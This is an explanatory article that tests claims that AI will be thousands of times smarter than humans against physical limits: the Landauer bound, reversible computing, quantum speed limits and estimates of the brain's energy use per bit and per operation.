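# How far artificial intelligence can exceed human thinking: energy, heat and the limits of particular tasks

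## What "many times smarter than a human" could mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the usual name for a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would surpass people at nearly all mental work. Forecasts of ASI often include a multiplier, and a recurring one comes from Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank Group. In a letter to investors, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) predicted that ASI would be ten thousand times more intelligent than humans and would arrive in about ten years. In December 2025, Son repeated the figure to the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, saying that the human brain is 10,000 times a goldfish's and that people would now become the fish, as AFP reported in *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025).

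Whether such a factor is possible depends partly on physics. Computing takes energy and gives off heat, and signals take time to travel, in brains and chips alike. It also depends on the task, since some problems have a best possible answer that no system can improve on. But we can't compare Son's number with these limits until it has a unit. We can check that a car is twice as fast as a bicycle by measuring both in kilometres per hour. To find out in 2034 whether Son was right or off by a factor of ten, we would need a similar quantity to measure in both a person and a machine.

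### What Son has compared with what

Son has changed how he compares AI with human intelligence. In February 2017 he predicted computers with an IQ 1,000 times the average human's, as Pressman (2017) reported in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*. In an October 2023 speech he predicted that AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030, according to Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023). TechSpot's *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here* reports that the same speech already included the factor of 10,000 over human intelligence, as a later stage about 20 years away.

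Those two figures are hard to put on one scale. If intelligence added up across people, ten times all of humanity would be about 80 billion times one person, and the later, supposedly greater machine, at 10,000 times one person, would be far less intelligent. Son presumably did not mean that intelligence adds up this way, but then it is unclear what "all of humanity" contributes to the comparison.

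The human used for comparison also changes. Son's 2024 letter refers to "humans", while Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, refers to the most intelligent person on the planet. In the letter, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as people do, would only match a human genius. In a speech that same month, Son put AGI at about ten times smarter than humans, as Robson (2024) reported in *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*. Together, the two statements imply the odd claim that a genius is about ten times smarter than other people.

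In June 2026 Son told CNBC that superintelligence was two years away, no longer ten (Quartz, 2026). In 陳's Chinese-language report of the same interview, *「超級智慧」即將到來！孫正義：AI正在設計OpenAI下一代模型*, he makes the more modest and more usable claim that within two years AI would be ahead in 70 to 80 per cent of fields of knowledge, and perhaps ten times as able as an average person in those fields. At SoftBank's annual meeting later that month, ASI was still defined as 10,000 times smarter than a human, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI' says SoftBank's Son*. When the host of a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone asked about the 10,000 figure, Son answered with a thousand, which he considered beyond doubt under any definition (华尔街见闻, *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*).

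Whether a machine can be a thousand times smarter than a human depends on the definition. Pocket calculators met some definitions decades ago, because they multiply long numbers a thousand times faster than a person with a pencil, but there are other definitions that no machine will ever meet.

The goldfish comparison has the same problem, because AFP's account gives no unit for the 10,000. A count of neurons, the cells that carry signals in a brain, might produce something like it. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a ten-thousandth of that is about 9 million, a believable number for a small fish. But a neuron count doesn't directly measure what a brain can do. A goldfish doesn't do long division at all, for example, so the difference between it and a human on that task isn't a factor of 10,000.

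### Units and parts

The joule is a unit of energy, roughly what it takes to lift a small apple by a metre. Power is the rate of using energy, and one watt is one joule per second, so a 10-watt lamp uses 600 joules in a minute. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million, a gigawatt a billion and a terawatt a trillion.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Son's 10,000 is four orders of magnitude and a million is six. The term is useful here because many figures about brains are rough, some uncertain by a factor of ten or more. With such figures, a twofold machine advantage means very little, but an advantage of six orders of magnitude will remain after almost any correction.

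Information is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and an on-off switch can store it. Eight bits make a byte.

Neurons in the brain signal mainly with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A spike travels along the neuron's fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and at each one it makes the next neuron somewhat more or less likely to spike. The strength of this effect varies between synapses, and learning changes it. One spike acting through one synapse is called a synaptic operation.

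In a computer, the corresponding small step is an arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The programs behind chatbots are artificial neural networks, which consist mostly of weights. Weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the next. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce a token, the model multiplies its weights by the incoming values and adds up the products. This takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations for each token.

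People often compare one such multiply-and-add to one synaptic operation, since both pass on a signal in proportion to the strength of a connection. The comparison is loose because a synapse also has chemistry and timing that a multiplication lacks, and neuroscientists have not agreed on how much arithmetic it would take to simulate one.

### Four readings of "smarter"

With these units, "10,000 times smarter" can be expressed as a gain, which is the machine's performance divided by the human's on one stated task and in one stated unit. The phrase could refer to at least four different gains.

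The machine might be more efficient, meaning that it does more work per joule. Efficiency depends on the accounting boundary, which is what one includes in the energy used. This could be the chip alone or the whole data centre with its cooling for the machine, and the brain alone or the whole body for the human.

"Many times smarter" could mean doing more work per second. In SoftBank's 2025 letter *It all began with a photo*, Son wrote that processing power and computational speed "may translate into raw intelligence", but that compassion and kindness mattered more. He was right to say "may", because a system that does a year of somebody's work in an hour has still done only that person's work. Speed improves the work where extra thinking time helps, and it helps unevenly. A chess player would choose a better move with a thousand hours than with one, though hardly a thousand times better.

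The machine might instead get better results on one task, with fewer mistakes or stronger moves. This is probably closest to what most people mean by smarter. Son's 2024 letter has one example that could be checked, by counting accidents. It says ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. The count would have to be for the same journeys at the same speeds, because a worldwide speed limit of walking pace would also prevent most serious accidents without requiring any intelligence.

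The last reading is that ASI does more total work because it runs on more hardware. This fits SoftBank's building plans and Son's picture of ASI as a network of AGI models that, in Robson's report, talk to each other like neurons in a brain. *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026) gives no multiplier for ASI but describes a project in Ohio with a 10-gigawatt AI data centre. The following month, Son forecast 100 trillion AI agents, programs that act on their own, and data centres needing about 3 terawatts by 2040, according to wallstreet-online's *SoftBank-Chef Son* (2026). That is 0.03 watts per agent if all of them run at once, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. So either most of the agents would be idle most of the time, or they would be very simple, or the forecast depends on a very bold assumption about efficiency.

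These readings can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A clerk checks 60 invoices an hour and catches 95 of every 100 errors. The clerk's body uses about 100 watts, or 6,000 joules per invoice. A machine checks 6,000 invoices an hour, catches 90 of every 100 errors and draws 20 kilowatts, or 12,000 joules per invoice. The firm buys ten of these machines.

| Measure | Clerk | Machine | Gain |
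|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices per million joules | 167 | 83 | 0.5 |
| Invoices per hour, one machine | 60 | 6,000 | 100 |
| Errors caught per 100 | 95 | 90 | 0.95 |
| Invoices per hour, ten machines | 60 | 60,000 | 1,000 |

The machine is a hundred times better than the clerk, half as good, or slightly worse, depending on the measure. Buying nine more of the same machine raises the first figure to a thousand. If the firm counts only the 20 watts used by the clerk's brain, the machine's performance per joule falls from half the clerk's to a tenth. Comparing the errors each one misses, rather than those each one catches, turns a 5 per cent difference into a factor of two, because the clerk misses 5 and the machine misses 10.

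### Four kinds of bound

The limits on a gain depend on the kind of gain. Physical laws constrain every machine and every brain, however much money is spent. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain small amount of heat. Such laws bear directly on work per second and work per joule, but have much less bearing on the quality of an answer.

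Engineering bounds depend on what people can build at a given date and price, such as how small they can make a switch, how fast they can move data out of memory, and how much heat they can remove. Son's 2024 letter identifies the supply of electricity as possibly the biggest bottleneck. Such bounds can be severe for years and then be overcome, so they are good evidence about what the next data centre can do but poor evidence of a permanent limit.

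Some limits come from the task itself. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw, so even a superintelligence could only draw against such a player. The task ceiling is the best result that any system could reach, however capable. The clerk already catches 95 errors in 100, so no machine can catch more than about 1.05 times as many. Much larger gains are possible where the human is far below the ceiling.

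The scale used to measure intelligence also limits what anyone can meaningfully claim. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is the freezing point of water. Saying "twice as much" requires a scale with a true zero, called a ratio scale, such as those for length and energy. IQ has no true zero, so Son's 2017 forecast of an IQ 1,000 times the average is not meaningful, regardless of physical limits. The later forecasts that AI will be some number of times "smarter" have a similar problem, because intelligence as a whole has no agreed unit.

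This doesn't rule out machines getting far ahead of humans. On If Anyone Builds It, a companion website to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, the page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* concedes that intelligence is not one simple quantity and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks, but argues that those bottlenecks need not be near the human level. Chimpanzee intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees. This is a good argument against expecting AI to stall at about human ability, but it doesn't support Son's figure of 10,000, because nobody can say how many times smarter than a chimpanzee a human is.

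A limit on brains does not automatically apply to machines. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on the share of food and blood that the body can spare, while a data centre can cover a field and have its own power station. The 10 gigawatts planned for a site in Ohio would match the power used by about 500 million human brains. Even if the hardware there needed 10,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same work, the site could do the work of 50,000 brains. So even a proof that brains are as efficient as physics allows would limit only the gain per joule, and total output could still grow with the supply of electricity.

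## The minimum energy a computation needs

Erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat, which at a given temperature is the same for a brain as for a chip. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated this minimum in 1961. It is kT ln 2 for each bit erased, and is called the Landauer limit. T is the temperature in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero. The Boltzmann constant k, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, converts temperature into energy, so kT is roughly the energy of one particle's random thermal motion. The natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, is about 0.693.

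### From two states to one

A simple one-bit memory is a particle that can sit in either of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well represents 0 and the right well represents 1. Suppose the particle is equally likely to be in either. Erasing the bit means applying a procedure that leaves the particle in the left well, wherever it began. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the limit from this memory in a few steps.

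1. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For N equally likely states it is k ln N, so the memory starts with k ln 2.
2. After the erasure only one state is possible, and k ln 1 is zero. The memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they take in heat Q. So Q/T is at least k ln 2, and Q is at least kT ln 2.

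The minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, and 2.97 × 10^-21 joules at 310 kelvin, body temperature. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could therefore power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Evidence from neuroscience is needed to determine how close the brain comes to that limit.

"Erasing" here means using a single procedure that leaves the particle on the left whichever side it started on. Erasing requires a minimum amount of energy because the procedure has to work for both starting points. If you know that the particle is on the right, you can move it to the left with no minimum energy, because one possible state becomes one other.

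A thought experiment by the physicist Leo Szilard shows why erasing a bit must take at least kT ln 2 of work. An experimenter slides a partition into the middle of a box containing one gas molecule, finds out which half the molecule is in, and records the answer as one bit. The molecule can then push the partition into the empty half like a piston, doing up to kT ln 2 of work with heat drawn from the surroundings. Everything is then as it was, except for the recorded bit. If erasing that bit took less than kT ln 2 of work, the experimenter could repeat the cycle forever and run an engine on the heat of the room, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Some physicists thought that the energy was needed to find out where the molecule was. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed that measurement can in principle require no energy, so erasure must require it, as Jun,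 Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) recount in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*.

### Tests with single particles

The limit went untested for about fifty years, largely because the heat is so small. Experimenters eventually tested it without measuring the heat directly. They recorded how the particle moved and calculated the heat it gave off from that motion and the known force on it at every moment.

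Bérut and others in Lyon published the first such test in 2012, and the 2015 paper is their fuller account. Their memory was a glass bead in water, two thousandths of a millimetre across. A laser beam jumping between two spots 10,000 times a second created two wells for the bead. To erase the memory, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the wells, moved the water cell so that the flow pushed the bead towards the chosen well, and brightened the laser again. Slower pushes released less heat. In units of kT, the average heat followed 0.693 + 8.15/τ, where τ is the length of the push in seconds, so a ten-second push released about 1.5 kT. When they estimated the heat for an infinitely slow push from the data, they got 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.693.

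The bead sometimes slipped back while the barrier was rising, so at most about 95 per cent of the runs ended in the right well. These failures matter because the minimum heat is lower for a procedure that sometimes fails to erase the bit. One that succeeds 80 per cent of the time need only release 0.19 kT. Bérut and colleagues therefore averaged only over the successful runs.

Jun and colleagues removed the need for that correction. They followed a fluorescent particle with a camera, and every hundredth of a second a computer set the voltages that pushed it, so that the particle moved as if it were in two wells of any shape they liked. With a barrier of 13 kT they achieved complete erasure, and the work needed in the slow limit was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier but did not tilt the wells. The particle could end up on either side, so two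 possible states remained two. This cost 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, close to nothing. The control is the best evidence in any of these tests that the cost comes from the erasing and not from the handling of the particle. (Single runs can fall below the limit, and some did, when a random kick happened to push the particle the right way. The limit applies to the average.)

Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, erased information using a tiny silicon springboard that bends by about a millionth of a millimetre. All 2,000 of their slowest erasures ended in the right state, and the energy per erasure, estimated from a fit, was 0.695 ± 0.012 kT. They also list other groups' tests on an electrical circuit, small magnets and a single trapped ion.

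*Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that tests of this kind count the heat from the particle but not the work of changing the wells around it, which it puts at several kT at least. The objection is fair, and if anything understates the omission. The Lyon laser never ran below 15 milliwatts, so in ten seconds it put out at least 0.15 joules, or 5 × 10^19 times the limit. But including the omitted energy can only raise the total, so the objection gives no reason to think that anyone could erase a bit for less than kT ln 2. It does mean that these experiments are not prototypes of a low-energy memory.

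The limit falls with temperature, but refrigeration takes at least as much energy as cooling saves. In October 2026 Amir, in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reported on a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C, about 4 kelvin, at an estimated five times the limit. If that means the limit at 4 kelvin, the bit uses about 2 × 10^-22 joules, less than a tenth of the limit at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 71 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a warm room. Including that work brings the total to five times the limit at room temperature, and real refrigerators need more.

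### Why fast erasure costs more

In all of these experiments, the energy used above kT ln 2 was roughly proportional to speed. Dago and Bellon (2021), in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, attributed this extra energy to drag and heating. A bead in water loses energy mainly to drag. A springboard in air has little drag, but it gives up heat slowly. Merging two wells into one is like squeezing a gas into half its volume. If you do it faster than the heat can escape, the gas warms up and pushes back harder.

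The extra work caused by trapped heat is limited. Even if no heat escapes during the squeeze, the work rises only from 0.693 kT to 1 kT, an increase of 44 per cent. A memory with very little friction can therefore be fast without wasting much energy. How slowly a memory must be driven also depends on its own settling time. The bead needed pushes of many seconds to get close to the limit, while the springboard, which settles in a few thousandths of a second, came within 10 per cent of it in a cycle of about a tenth of a second.

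Computers use far more energy than the minimum. Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies of their day at about 1,000 kT. *Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (Dago, Ciliberto and Bellon, 2023) suggests that the extra energy needed for speed could explain why fast devices use so much. Another reason is probably that a memory must be reliable. In the Lyon experiment, a barrier of 2.2 kT held the bead for about 10 seconds on average, and one of just over 8 kT held it for about 3,000 seconds. A computer has to hold billions of bits for far longer than that, so it needs higher barriers. A device could in principle recover the energy used to raise a barrier, but ordinary chips turn it into heat.

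### Computing without erasing

The derivation depends on two states becoming one, which happens in many computing steps. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The inputs 00, 01 and 10 all give 0, so nobody can tell from a 0 which pair produced it. If all four input pairs are equally likely, they carry 2 bits and the output carries 0.81. A gate that keeps only the output therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat.

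But a computer doesn't have to use such gates. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines reversible computing as computing in which every output state comes from exactly one input state. The controlled-NOT gate, which is reversible, takes two bits, z and m, leaves z unchanged, and flips m if z is 1.

| z and m before | z and m after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

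The gate turns its four possible inputs into four different outputs, and using it twice restores the original bits. If m starts as 0, it ends as a copy of z. The Toffoli gate is a similar gate that acts on three bits, flipping c if a and b are both 1. If c starts as 0, it ends as "a AND b", while a and b keep their values.

Intermediate results pile up during a calculation, and clearing them away directly would be erasure. In 1973 Bennett found a way to clear them without erasing them. As Works in Progress' *computers of the future* describes it, the computer completes the calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards. For example, suppose a and b are 1, while c and a fourth bit, d, are 0. The Toffoli gate turns c into 1, a controlled-NOT copies c into d, and the Toffoli gate, used again, turns c back into 0. Now d holds the answer and the other three bits are as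 they were. In a long calculation, c stands for millions of intermediate bits, and running backwards clears them all without erasure. If the answer is ten bits long, freeing the memory that holds it later takes the energy of ten erasures, not millions.

Experiments support the claim that such steps can be done with little energy loss. Besides the control run by Jun and colleagues, *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites a test in which charge moved across a resistor without loss of information, and the energy lost was much less than kT ln 2.

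Reversible computing takes extra time and memory. Running a calculation forwards and then backwards doubles the number of steps, and a calculation of a million steps may have to store a million intermediate records on the way. The computer can use less memory by taking more steps. For example, it can divide the million steps into 1,000 stretches of 1,000, save a snapshot after each stretch, and run that stretch backwards to clear its records before starting the next. It then holds at most about 1,000 records and 1,000 snapshots, which takes less memory if the snapshots are small. Clearing the snapshots at the end means running every stretch again in both directions, so the total is about four million steps.

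Reversible steps also have to be slow to release little heat, for the same reason that erasures do. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, calculated how the heat of a reversible computer falls with its speed, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). If the heat per step is proportional to speed, a chip at half speed uses a quarter of the power, and two of them do the original work with half the power. Ten chips at a tenth of the speed would do it with a tenth of the power. This suits AI, where many chips can work on parts of a problem at once. It doesn't help with a chain of steps that each depend on the previous result, which would take ten times as long at a tenth of the speed.

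### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Vaire tested a chip of this kind, Ice River, in August 2025. It used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The chip combines reversible logic with a power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so that energy swings back and forth like a pendulum instead of turning into heat at every switch. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, says that both parts are needed to recover a meaningful amount of energy.

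If a switch uses 1,000 kT, the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is less than a thousandth of that. The 30 per cent saving must therefore come almost entirely from recovering electrical energy that other chips waste. It is a gain of only 1.4 times, whereas Von Hippel (2025), in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, reports a theoretical gain of up to 4,000 times and a plan for a competitive chip in 2027 or 2028.

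Ice River was not meant to compete. In eeNews Europe's *vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, Earley said its logic was deliberately simple, with just adders and shift registers (circuits that pass bits along a row). He said a second chip would concentrate on the logic. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. A year later, that still looked right. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* described the component as promising but said more demonstration chips would have to follow. Vaire Computing says it has a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years", but none of the article titles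 it lists for 2026 announces a new chip.

### Bits learned per joule

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) measures an intelligent system by what it learns rather than what it erases. The measure is how many bits about its environment the system can store for each joule of heat. Let Z stand for the unknown facts about the environment and W for the system's internal state. The bits learned are the information W holds about Z after an episode, beyond what it held before, written I(W after; Z | W before).

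The bound combines two known results. An inequality from the physics of small systems limits the bits a learner takes in from its data to (ΔS + Q/T) / (k ln 2), where Q is the heat it gives off and ΔS is the change in its own entropy. The learner also can't gain more bits about the environment than about the data, because it learns about the environment only through the data. If it works in a closed cycle, reusing its memory and returning to the same entropy each time, ΔS is zero and it can learn at most Q / (kT ln 2) bits. At 300 kelvin this is 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat.

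Takahashi and Hayashi use the controlled-NOT gate to prove that the closed cycle is essential. Suppose that n blank bits, all set to 0, arrive from outside the accounting boundary, and the energy needed to prepare them isn't counted. Apply the gate to each bit of Z and the matching blank bit. The memory now holds a perfect copy of Z, so the system has learned all the information in Z. It has erased nothing, and if the gates run slowly enough, the heat released inside the boundary can be arbitrarily small. The number of bits learned per joule therefore has no upper limit.

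The missing energy is what it takes to make the memory blank in the first place, and including it restores the bound. The amount is tiny, though. At the Landauer limit, blanking a terabyte of memory (8 × 10^12 bits) takes about 23 billionths of a joule. The proof mostly shows how badly an efficiency figure can mislead when it leaves out a useful input, such as blank memory.

As an example, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two small language models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B. The larger one predicts a test text better, saving 0.45 bits per token, and they estimate that its training took 4.4 billion joules more. Over a billion tokens, this comes to about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the bound. But the number of tokens is arbitrary, and the same models would score a thousand times higher on a trillion. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the result depends on conventions.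 The bound also counts all bits about Z, useful or not, so a system could come close to it and still be poor at reaching any goal.

### The quantum limits on speed

Reversible computing can avoid the heat of erasure, but quantum mechanics also limits how fast any system can change. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system needs a time of at least h/4E to move from one state to a fully distinguishable one, where E is its average energy above the lowest possible and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The system must contain this energy but need not turn it into heat.

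For a switch with an energy of 1,000 kT at room temperature, the shortest possible switching time is 4 × 10^-17 seconds. One tick of a 3-gigahertz chip lasts about eight million times longer. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the same rule to an imaginary one-kilogram computer that could use its entire mass as energy, about as much as a 20-megaton bomb releases. He calculated a maximum of 5 × 10^50 operations per second. A machine performing 10^27 operations per second would be more than 23 orders of magnitude slower.

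## How close the brain comes to the minimum

At the Landauer limit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. How close the brain comes to this rate depends on where its energy goes and how many bits it erases. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about the first but very little about the second, so published estimates of the gap between the brain and the limit range from a factor of 1.26 to about 100 million.

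### Where the 20 watts go

Brain cells get energy by splitting ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a small molecule that they make from glucose. Splitting one ATP molecule releases about 20 kT, according to *Cytoskeletal Signaling*, a paper on how neurons might store memories. Even a cell that split only one ATP molecule to erase a bit would therefore use about 29 times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit.

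Making ATP wastes energy too. A cell gets about 31 ATP molecules from one molecule of glucose, and these carry a little over half of the energy that burning the glucose would release. Of the 20 watts the brain gets from glucose, roughly 9 watts are lost as heat in making ATP, which leaves about 11 watts for the cells to use.

Ion pumps use more than half of those 11 watts. They push sodium ions out of each neuron and pull potassium ions in, which keeps the inside of a resting neuron about 0.07 volts below the outside. During a spike, channels in the neuron's membrane open and sodium rushes in. This needs no ATP, but the pumps then use one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they push back out. Restoring the ions after a single spike in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, takes about two billion ATP molecules. If each of the cortex's 16 billion or so neurons fired once a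 second, spikes alone would take nearly 3 watts.

At a synapse, the spike makes the first neuron release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that opens channels in the next neuron. More ions flow in, and the pumps must remove them too. The first neuron also has to collect the neurotransmitter and repackage it. Even a silent neuron leaks ions and has to keep pumping. The rest of the energy goes on upkeep, such as replacing worn-out proteins and membranes.

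Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, estimates that spikes and synaptic transmission use roughly equal amounts of energy when neurons fire five times a second. The chemical changes behind learning use much less, at 4 to 11 per cent of the energy of synaptic transmission when firing rates are low. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) attributes most of the cortex's energy use to synapses, often 90 per cent or more. The two estimates don't quite agree, probably because they differ in how they separate the energy of a spike from that of the synapses it drives. The 2012 paper also estimates that a single synapse in the primate cortex uses between 160,000 and 280,000 ATP molecules per second. That is enough energy to erase about 5 to 8 million bits at the theoretical minimum, while a typical cortical synapse handles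 perhaps one spike in that second.

Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory of brain-scanning studies that tracked glucose use and blood flow. The review found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5 per cent more energy than a resting one. An hour of mental arithmetic therefore takes about 21 watt-hours if we count all the energy the brain uses, or about 1 watt-hour if we count only the increase above rest. Anyone comparing the brain with a machine has to choose between these figures, which differ by a factor of about 20.

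### What a bit costs in nerve tissue

The best-known measurement of the energy nerve tissue uses per bit comes from blowflies. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues recorded the electrical responses of cells in the blowfly's eye to light. They used the signal-to-noise ratio to calculate how many bits per second the cells passed on, and the ion currents to estimate how much ATP the cells' ion pumps would need. Sending one bit across a synapse took about 10^4 ATP molecules, a figure that *Brain activity and cognition* (Collell and Fauquet, 2015) uses in its account of the brain's thermodynamics. A bit carried within a cell, by a smoothly varying voltage or by spikes, took 10^6 to 10^7 ATP molecules.

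At 20 kT per ATP molecule, a bit sent across a synapse uses about 290,000 times the Landauer limit, and a bit carried by spikes uses 30 to 300 million times the limit. For storage, Karbowski estimates that a synapse uses about 5 × 10^6 kT per bit learned, or 7 million times the limit. These comparisons slightly overstate the fly's inefficiency, because the limit applies to erasing a bit and not to sending one. But a synapse has to return to its resting state before it can carry the next signal, so it does erase something each time.

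Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the cortex's energy differently. They define computation as a neuron adding up synaptic signals until the total is high enough for a spike. Communication is mostly sending that spike along the neuron's fibre to other cells. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. These estimates are not very firm. Less than a year earlier, in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), the same researchers put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much.

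Levy and Calvert also compared a neuron's computation with the best possible number of bits per joule and found it worse by a factor of 10^8. The blowfly's factor of 290,000 is much smaller because it is for a bit arriving through one synapse, whereas Levy and Calvert count the bits that a neuron produces after combining its inputs. They estimate that a neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic signals to fire. If each signal uses about as much energy as it does in the fly, 2,000 of them use 6 × 10^8 times the minimum for one bit, and the neuron's output is perhaps a few bits, so the two results are roughly consistent. Most of the neuron's apparent waste comes from taking in thousands of signals and sending out one.

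### How many operations the brain performs

Another way to find the gap is to estimate how much computing the brain does and calculate the minimum energy that would take. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would have to perform to match the brain at its tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

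Carlsmith gave most weight to building up his estimate from the brain's parts. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations to imitate each synaptic operation, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations per second in total. Another method takes a part of the brain that artificial systems already imitate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusted this method less, because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does or how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He only sketched a method based on how much information moves around the brain.

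The remaining method uses the Landauer limit. If the brain has to erase at least one bit for every operation a computer would need to imitate it, its 20 watts can support the equivalent of at most 7 × 10^21 operations per second. Carlsmith thought the true requirement was unlikely to be higher, but he didn't consider the argument conclusive, because the brain might contain processes that erase few bits but take many arithmetic operations to imitate.

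He concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent. At 10^15 operations per second, the brain would use 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, or about 7 million times the Landauer limit. This doesn't show that the brain is wasteful, because a synaptic operation might require far more energy than erasing one bit. The longest argument about the brain's efficiency is about whether it does.

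### Cannell's argument and the reply

The AI and neuroscience writer Jacob Cannell argued in his 2022 post *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is probably within about an order of magnitude of the energy limits for a computer of its size. He did not dispute that a synapse uses far more than kT ln 2, but he argued that no working computer could get anywhere near that figure, so we should compare the brain with a much higher minimum. The blogger DaemonicSigil replied in 2023 with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

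Cannell takes the energy of a reliable bit to be 1 electronvolt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. This is about 50 times the Landauer limit at room temperature, which is about 0.02 electronvolts. A bit held by a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts is useless, because thermal noise makes it wrong 49 per cent of the time. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts reduces the error rate to 1 per cent, but a computer with billions of switches needs a much lower rate and so a barrier closer to 1 electronvolt.

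DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high barrier but argues that the computer can recover most of the barrier's energy when it lowers the barrier again, so only kT ln 2 has to turn into heat. Michael Frank (now at Vaire) makes the same point in a paper that Cannell cites, one section after the equation Cannell used. The particle experiment by Jun and colleagues also supports the reply, since their barrier was about 18 times as high as the average work that a slow erasure took. The need to go slowly doesn't necessarily rule this out for a brain, because molecules settle much faster than the particles and springboards in such experiments.

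Cannell replied in the comments that every conventional computer loses the whole barrier energy at each step, and that Frank's later section is about hypothetical reversible machines. Both statements are true of present-day chips, but they imply that the 1 electronvolt figure results from how people build computers rather than from the second law.

The next premise concerns wiring, which fills most of the volume of both brains and chips. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long. Each tile loses up to 1 electronvolt because it has to pass the bit on reliably. That is roughly 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), which agrees well with measurements on real chips. The brain has around a million kilometres of fibres. If they carry 10 bits per second on average, the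 model gives about 1 watt for the brain's wiring. Levy and Calvert's figure for communication in the cortex, 3.5 watts, is not far above that.

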